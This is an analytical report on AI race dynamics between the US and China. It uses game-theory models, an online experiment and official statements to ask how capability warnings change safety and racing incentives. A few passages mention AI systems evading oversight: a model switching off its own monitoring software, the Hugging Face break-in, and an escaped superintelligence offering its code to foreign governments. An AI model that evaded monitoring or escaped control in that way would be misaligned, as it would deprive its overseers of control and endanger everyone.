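Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms every team equally.

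A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Two hostile states might have an enmity of 0.9, so each gets 0.1 from the other's safe win.

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, so a follower with a gap of 0.1 could catch up by giving up a tenth of full safety. For the follower that needs nine months to build a model and three more to test it, skipping every test would save three months, so a gap of 1 is roughly a three-month lead and a gap of 0.1 is about nine days.

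Armstrong and colleagues then find the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Level of safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if μ = 1.44 | Risk of disaster if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
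| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ (2 × enmity) | 20% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | own capability ÷ (1 + enmity) | 49.5% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | gap ÷ enmity, for the leader | 49.5% | 27% |

The race is safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. Each team then has an even chance of already being ahead, and if it is ahead, cutting safety would only add risk. Governments, however, know roughly what their own laboratories can do, so before a warning they are closer to the second row.

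Whether a race is riskier when both teams' capabilities are public depends on μ and on the enmity between the teams. When μ is large, teams usually differ a lot in capability. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so once μ is large enough, doubling it cuts the risk to a quarter. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the teams being close in capability, and doubling μ only roughly halves the chance of that. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer when both μ and enmity are low.

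### Why a close race is the dangerous one

Suppose both sides know both capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking would give the follower almost a 40% chance of a safe win, worth nearly 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it a 50% chance of getting 0.1, worth 0.05. The leader expects the follower to overtake, so it lowers its own safety level until the follower would no longer gain by doing so.

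If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win with a safety level just under s minus the gap. It is content to stay behind only if

s − gap ≤ (1 − enmity) × s

which simplifies to s ≤ gap ÷ enmity. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and gap ÷ enmity. The risk of disaster is whatever is left.

| Gap | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.9 |
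|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

At a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.9, both states can see that the race will probably end in disaster, and neither gains by being more careful alone. At a gap of 0.9 and the same enmity, the follower could overtake a fully safe leader only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. It would then have just under a 10% chance of a safe win, which is worth slightly less than the 0.1 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be as careful as it likes.

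Disclosure can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. At enmity 0.9, a leader with a capability of 1.4 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 1.4 ÷ 1.9, or 0.74, which leaves a 26% risk. If both sides then learn each other's capability, the risk rises to 89% if the follower's capability is 1.3 and falls to zero if it is 0.4. At this enmity, disclosure makes the race safer only if the gap is more than about 47% of the leader's capability.

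The gap between the United States and China might count as wide when measured in months. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If dropping safety work saves three months, the gap is 2 to 4 times the time saved, far more than the 0.9 times at which the pressure disappears. But a follower might save more than three months if it also gave up on security, monitoring and gradual release. The effect of a warning also depends on what the follower believed before. If Beijing thought it was a year behind and learned it was only one month behind, the warning would make a calm race dangerous.

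### How luck changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model, with two states, and let the weaker one sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

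e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the race's *decisiveness*. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, a small lead becomes more and more likely to win, until the race is fully decisive and the result is the same as in the earlier model.

The effect is easiest to work out for two equally capable states that know they are equal. Suppose both choose safety level s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by m × d ÷ 4. Winning is worth enmity × s more than losing, so the state gains m × d × enmity × s ÷ 4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of d ÷ 2. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2 ÷ (m × enmity).

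| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 in performance wins | Risk of disaster between known equals, enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% |

Up to a decisiveness of about 2.2, neither state gives up any safety, even though each knows there is little or no gap between them, because cutting corners would gain it too little.

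Luck makes states more careful, but the effect is weaker when each knows only its own capability. In a close race where capabilities are public, the two scores are almost level, so a little luck removes much of the advantage of cutting corners, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the winner and loser tend to be further apart, so a little luck hardly changes who wins or what the states choose. Public information is therefore riskier than private information in very decisive races, but safer in less decisive ones. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the result of Armstrong and colleagues holds only when decisiveness is high.

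Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risks for an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, and which of the two cases is riskier changes at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a side with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time, so the outcome still depends slightly on luck. The threshold of 6 is specific to those settings.

The article's condition for public information to be riskier in a fully decisive race may be a mistake. At an enmity of 0.9, it requires μ to be above 2.84, but the plot uses 1.44. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the boundary at almost exactly 1.44, where both risks are 49.5%. If their formulas are right, the extra danger from public information in this plot appears above a decisiveness of 6 and fades again as luck disappears. With a wider spread of capabilities, the extra danger would last. At a μ of 3, public information still roughly doubles the risk in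 a fully decisive race, from 13% to 27%.

### How decisive an AI race is

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one and researchers know what they need to do, and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works.

In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. The government greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

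AI in 2026 looks fairly decisive by this standard, since laboratories mostly improve on existing models and can see that more computing power clearly helps. But Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. If a lead lasts only until the next release, winning one round may not matter much, which would make the race less decisive and losing it less harmful. What matters is how decisive the states believe the race is, and Beijing and Washington may disagree. A warning could also change their beliefs. If Washington mentioned that it had reached the hospital capability just by training a larger version of an existing model, Beijing might decide that the next steps were predictable and that any lead would be hard to overturn.

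In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that even moderate uncertainty about the path of a technology makes close rivals unwilling to cut corners. They point out that top AI laboratories published their capabilities and still invested in safety. That is weak evidence, because companies have other reasons to do both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also caution against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

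### A warning informs only one side

These models compare races in which both states know both capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. A capability warning falls in between, because the follower learns about the leader but the leader learns nothing about the follower.

Neither paper solves that case, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a fully decisive race has an enmity of 0.9 and a leader with a capability of 1.4. The leader sends a warning but keeps the safety level of 0.74 that it chose without knowing its rival's capability. The follower then does whatever is best for itself.

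| Follower's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if only the follower knows both | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26% | 36% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 76% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 26% | 0% |

To win, a follower at 1.3 only has to cut its safety to just under 0.64, while a follower at 0.9 has to cut it to about 0.24. The weaker follower does so because it would rather take a 76% risk of disaster than let the leader win. A leader that knew how close this follower was would have left it less room to overtake.

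A follower at 0.4 can't overtake the leader even with no safety. The follower learns this from the warning, but the leader still doesn't know that it can't be overtaken and keeps taking a 26% risk. In these models, a wide gap makes the race safe mainly because the leader learns that it can be careful without losing its lead, and it can't learn that from its own warning.

The middle column holds the leader's choice fixed, which is unrealistic because a leader that had just revealed its capability would expect a close follower to respond and might cut its own safety in advance. The leader may also already know a good deal about the follower. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so the United States may be able to estimate the gap without a reply from China. For those two countries, the right-hand column may be a better guide than the middle one, at least for models that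 Chinese companies release.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A follower's AI could run out of control or leak to criminals even if the leader stayed ahead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full loss of performance from its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and so provides less safety. In the fully decisive race in which nobody knows anything, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, each state's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 if both states' safety counts equally. A one-sided warning would do more good when the loser's safety matters and the gap is wide, since a follower that stopped cutting corners would itself make the world safer.

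Both models also fix each state's resources in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version in which states decide how much to spend and can stay out of the race. As they stand, the models can't show whether a frightened follower would buy more chips or a discouraged one would stop buying them.

### Followers who give up and followers who gamble

Economists have studied speed more directly, usually by modeling companies racing for a patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models two competitors who choose how much effort to put into reaching a finish line. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. A follower that learns it is far behind slows down because more effort probably won't win it the prize, a response known as the *discouragement effect*. This is consistent with the models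 of safety, since close races are the most intense and wide ones are calmer.

News of a rival's progress can also be encouraging. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), by Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir, studies races toward a goal that may turn out to be impossible. A follower that hears of a rival's progress learns that it is behind, but also that the project is more likely to work. A capability warning would convey both. A close follower might be encouraged by the better odds of success and hardly discouraged by being behind. A follower that was far behind might give up on the race, or might seriously fund a project it had previously thought hopeless.

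Whether followers give up also depends on whether they have to retrace the leader's steps. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a small lead can make a rival drop out if the rival has no way to jump ahead. A rival that can leapfrog the leader with its own discovery has a reason to stay in. Some leapfrogging seems possible in AI. DeepSeek's R1 showed that better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, although it was closer to catching up than to jumping ahead. A Chinese laboratory that learned it was a year behind on the usual path might put more people on unusual ones, and counting chips would not reveal this kind of racing.

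A follower with little chance of winning may also gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

Bitter enemies may be the least likely to be discouraged by a wide gap. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of that work, report that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. They give the example of North Korea, a weak state hostile enough to start a nuclear weapons program anyway.

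UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. The companies may keep racing toward AGI even after its expected value has become negative. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A government that reasoned this way would not drop out just because a warning made the race look more dangerous.

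The history is hard to interpret because these effects can overlap. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the response to Sputnik as a close race that public knowledge intensified. They treat the missile gap as a case where private information led the United States to believe wrongly that it was far behind and to build faster.

### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people race each other in an online game. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person ran a company competing with the other's. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

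Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely than others to choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two, but the preprint gives conflicting accounts of whether its members took more risks or fewer.

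The finding in the title came from a further analysis of the data. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence for this is thin, because the result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). If the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, those who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

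The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player who had chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered statistical model, though, the rival's last move and the size of the gap both narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057 and 0.064). Each choice also depends on everything that came before it, so these figures don't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

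If the pattern holds, a follower may care more about whether the leader is cutting corners on safety than about the exact size of its lead. A warning that made Beijing think American laboratories had rushed could then do more harm than one that revealed a larger lead but described careful testing.

The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, competing for small sums. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the game theorists' models hurts everyone. The players could also see each other's progress throughout, so the experiment measures how people react to a known gap and can't show what happens when they learn of one. To test that, researchers could hide the players' positions and then reveal the leader's to the follower halfway through.

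## Whether the warning reveals a danger or an advantage

In the races described so far, the follower knew what it was racing for and only had to learn how far behind it was. A warning can also change how valuable the follower thinks the prize is and how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose the United States tells China that its newest model switched off its own monitoring software. China may decide that such models are risky to build, and test its own more carefully. Suppose instead that China is just as far behind, but the United States says the model can take over a power company's network. China may then decide that it needs a model like that soon.

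A crossing is *hazard-revealing* if it mainly shows a danger to everyone, including the developer, and *advantage-revealing* if it mainly shows a power that its owner could use against others.

### Who gets hurt and who could gain

| Crossing | Who could get hurt | Who could profit | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | The developer first, then anyone | Almost nobody | Hazard |
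| Help with biological weapons | Everyone, since viruses cross borders | Terrorists, or a very reckless state | Mostly hazard |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Whoever the owner, or a thief, decides to attack | The owner, in attack and in defense | Mostly advantage |
| Automated AI research | Rivals who fall behind, and everyone if control fails | The owner, wherever better AI is useful | Both |

Most crossings reveal both a danger and an advantage. Escape is the clearest danger, but a model has to be skilled to escape, and governments want many of the same skills. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate the rules meant to constrain them. The break-in also showed foreign governments how well those systems could attack a company. A rival might even benefit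 directly from an escape. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an escaped superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might send its own source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

A government can't keep a contagious virus out of its own cities, so it would gain little from a biological weapon unless it had vaccinated its people first. Even so, some analysts worry that AI could help states as well as terrorists invent such weapons. If Beijing suspected the United States of running a secret weapons program, it might take a warning that AI can do this as a sign that the program was going well.

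Cyberattack capability is harder to classify as a danger or an advantage, because the same model can break into software or repair it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on American competition with China, credits Mythos with helping to repair Firefox. It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A reader in Beijing could swap the two countries and find the argument equally convincing. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 called this kind of AI a national strategic asset for both defense and attack, according to HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI*, which relays a Reuters report.

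A warning about automated AI research reveals both a danger and an advantage, and a more impressive result gives the receiver more reason for both fear and envy. An AI that can do a researcher's job helps its owner build a better AI, which is then a better researcher, so the owner could pull further ahead with every round. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people are also most likely to lose control during this loop. Methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and engineers would have very little time to invent new methods.

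A government that receives a safety warning decides for itself what the warning reveals. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count and tests of it are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments can therefore disagree about how a system affects the balance of power. Agencies within one government can also disagree. China's health ministry might read a report about the hospital test as news of a danger to patients, while its army might read it as news of an American weapon.

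### How each reading changes the incentive to race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which both the danger and the prize can vary. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). They can race only by going faster, not by spending less on safety. The world's safety work advances at a fixed speed, g, which is more than 0 but less than 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once the more capable firm gets ahead, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which such disasters strike.

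A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's progress. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both pace, slowing from full speed to g, they stay level with safety and escape the hazard. Each firm gives up (1 − g) × α in profit growth from its own progress, but its rival's slowdown saves it (1 − g) × β, so the net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, each firm would prefer that both raced. By racing, each can get at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing can't be sustained.

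A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g) × α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is greater than that loss, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while than race, even if its rival never slows down.

| Hazard | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not racing at every moment |

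In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race too.

Suppose that g is 0.5, β is 1, firms discount future profits at a rate of 4, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If α is 2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so pacing is possible. If one unit of time is ten years, the hazard is roughly a 9% chance of disaster each year, and a firm values profit a year from now about two-thirds as much as profit today.

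Now suppose a warning persuades the receiver that the technology is far more profitable than it thought, and that α is really 4. The hazard hasn't changed, but it is now below both cutoffs.

| | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper cutoff | 1 | 2 |
| Value of pacing together | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Value of racing together | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Stable at a hazard of 0.9 | Racing and pacing | Racing only |

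The values come from the formulas 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) for pacing and 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard) for racing, where r is the discount rate. "Racing only" means permanent pacing is no longer possible. The firms might still slow down occasionally, because Fudenberg and Koh can rule that out only for somewhat more impatient firms, with a discount rate above about 4.8.

A warning that raises the believed hazard has the opposite effect. With α at 2, a receiver that put the hazard at 0.4 would see no point in pacing, but it might agree to pace if the warning raised its estimate to 0.9. At a believed hazard of 1.1, racing at every moment would no longer be stable.

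Most warnings would raise both α and the hazard. When g is 0.5, the hazard has to rise by half a point for each point α rises to keep the incentives unchanged. A warning that raised α from 2 to 4 would therefore have to raise the hazard from 0.9 to 1.9. If the hazard rose to less than 1.5, pacing would be impossible despite the added danger.

The kind of advantage matters too. Suppose the warning convinces the receiver that a rival's progress would hurt it badly, so that β rises to 3 while α rises to 4. The lower cutoff falls back to 0.5, and pacing is possible again at a hazard of 0.9. When most of what one side gains comes at the other's expense, the two lose little by slowing down together. A capability that is useful only against a rival is therefore better suited to mutual restraint than one that also makes its owner rich. Racing also remains stable, though, unless the hazard exceeds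 2. The result also depends on each firm immediately seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when progress stays hidden for a time.

Convincing one party is enough to end pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms with different profits, and in that case permanent pacing works only if each firm prefers it to racing. So if Beijing alone came to believe in the higher α, Washington's willingness wouldn't be enough to sustain pacing.

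However, a follower that speeds up after a warning may still be following the pacing strategy. In this model, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, even when both firms follow that strategy. The two strategies differ in whether the leader waits for the follower and whether both firms hold back once they are level.

A warning can also come too late. Capabilities already ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms still face the risk while they wait for safety to catch up. With α at 2 and the other numbers as before, two level firms will both pause if the wait is shorter than about 11 months and both race if it is longer.

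The model describes firms that maximize profits, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that it might apply to the United States and China. Governments have citizens to protect, and they note that players who counted the wider losses from a disaster would find pacing easier. Governments also fear each other in ways that firms don't. The model also contains no warnings, since both firms know the hazard and the profits from the start. It is a better guide to whether a warning would speed up or slow down the race than to the size of the effect.

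### Whether a decisive advantage makes racing rational

Some people expect the prize to be much bigger than profit. They think the first state to build a powerful enough AI will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate every other state. (This differs from the decisiveness of a race, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.) A warning about automated AI research would be evidence for this view.

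Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while others don't will have a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who has that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They illustrate the case with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

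Katzke and Futerman also assume that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If AI could overwhelm any army, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the project before it was finished. The few people who controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that each state would rather have neither build the system than build it alone.

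That preference turns the prisoner's dilemma into a *trust dilemma*, in which a state wants to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

A state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back in this game. If it thinks there is a chance p that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so it should hold back if p is more than one in nine. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, the state would need to think its rival at least as likely to hold back as to race.

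The two sides of this dispute mainly disagree about whether it is better to race alone or to hold back together. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If racing alone carried more than a 25% risk of a disaster valued at 0, its expected value would fall below 3, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. A warning could change the value states place on racing alone, lowering it by revealing a hazard or raising it by revealing an advantage.

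Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a state might race even though it knows the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it will build. Now suppose China is making the same calculation about the United States. A warning that an American model had escaped control might raise China's estimate of the risk of losing control from 10% to 30%, and it would hold back. A warning that American laboratories had automated most of their research might instead raise its estimate of the chance that the United States will build superintelligence from 20% to 50%, and China would build its own.

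However, the chance that the rival builds depends partly on what each state does. Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could lower it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if talk of a race takes hold.

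Anthropic takes a position between the two. It wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it thinks neck-and-neck competition would push laboratories to skip safety measures. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. But it objects to the word "race" because it sees no point at which one side wins for good. Anthropic would gain commercially from the export controls it recommends, though its argument fits the models in which a wide gap makes a race less intense. A wide gap could have the opposite effect if the prize is decisive. According to Katzke and Futerman, a nuclear-armed rival would tolerate an American project only if the rival thought it had a good chance of winning, which requires a close race.

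The assumption of a decisive advantage may also be wrong. Katzke and Futerman say such an advantage requires a sudden leap in military power and a way around nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere in time. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and that others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's computing project, though either might take that risk if it could see the rival's AI improving explosively.

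Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong if, as they assume, governments see the advantage and the danger together. A warning that reveals an advantage may not show them both. It could give a government new evidence that AI would bring the winner a decisive advantage, but no evidence that the winner might lose control of the AI. The government would then see the case for racing but not the reasons against it.

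### How officials describe the same capabilities

American officials describe AI as both a danger and an advantage, sometimes in the same week. President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. In Shenzhen in November, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who presented the new dialogue with China as protection against shared risks, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the meeting, he described the American lead as the best defense against Chinese models.

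American policy can be just as hard to classify. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a weaker version of Mythos, citing national security. A government might do this because it thinks a model is too dangerous to spread or because it wants to keep an advantage over its rivals, and an official in Beijing couldn't tell which from the order alone.

Chinese officials tend to speak of a hazard when discussing AI in general and of an advantage when discussing American power. On 27 August Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of placing cyberattack capabilities in China's critical infrastructure for possible large-scale destructive operations, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Ten weeks later his colleague Mao Ning responded to a British claim that China was highly likely to make frequent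 use of AI for hacking by 2028. She dismissed the claim as an attempt to suppress China's AI development, called the cyber risks of AI a common challenge for all countries, and asked for new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*.

The two governments also disagree about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale to extract the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral method, also used by American companies. It called the accusation part of a pursuit of technological hegemony, but said that China was willing to hold talks on AI as an equal, according to National Law Review's *China’s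 Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). In the ministry's view, the United States was trying to monopolize abilities that the American agencies regarded as property in need of protection.

Even a call for restraint can sound like an attempt to gain an advantage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and also described China's AI as a threat to American security. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that threat narratives and malicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI. A capability warning from Washington that included a similar remark about China might get a similar response.

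The governments come closest to agreeing on human control of military decisions, but neither put the Shenzhen agreement on it in a written statement. Requiring a human to approve each decision also slows a commander down in wartime, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies.

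## Whether an announcement helps rivals copy the capability

If the Chinese government read the hospital test as news of an American weapon and wanted one too, Chinese laboratories would still have to work out how to train a similar model. The announcement itself might help them. Some of these laboratories are already good *fast followers*, developers that reproduce a capability soon after another developer has shown it to be possible.

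### What an announcement can give away

An announcement can reveal that the capability is possible, roughly what it cost, and which method worked. It can also give others access to outputs they can use for training. A company that sells a model and publishes a detailed paper about it gives away all of this. A short message between governments might reveal only that the capability is possible.

Suppose engineers at a Chinese laboratory know five methods that might produce a model like the one in the hospital test. Each method takes two months to try, and the engineers can try only one at a time. They think there is a 50% chance that none of the methods works. If they heard that an American laboratory had succeeded, they would assume it had used one of the five.

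| What the engineers know | Chance that one of the methods works | Average time to find it, if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the American model | 50% | 6 months |
| The capability is possible | 100% | 6 months |
| It is possible, and cost too little for two of the methods | 100% | 4 months |
| Which method worked | 100% | 2 months |

Learning that the capability is possible keeps the engineers from giving up, though it doesn't shorten the search. Without the news, three failures in a row would leave them only 29% sure that one of the two remaining methods works, and their managers might cancel the project. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories see a breakthrough, realize they can do it too, and put more effort into it.

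Announcing how much a capability cost to develop can either help or discourage rivals. If the figure is low, they can rule out expensive methods, and laboratories with small budgets are more likely to try, though these laboratories may decide they can't afford it if the figure is high.

In the essay's example, knowing the method saves the most time, but the engineers still have to spend about three months training the model while the leader gains further ground. Access to the leader's outputs can make that training much cheaper.

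### How distillation works

To distill a model (the teacher), developers send it many questions, keep the useful answers and train a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the strict sense, distillation means training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. Outside customers normally see only the finished answers, but those are also useful for training.

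Copying can start soon after a release. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. By November, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had described using o1's answers to train an Alibaba model. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could make developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

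The essay estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. This matters to Chinese companies because they have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Distillation would narrow a gap of that size but probably not close it.

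Smaller models also learn less from distillation. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. The smallest, about a twentieth the size of the largest, scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error as well as from a stronger model's answers.

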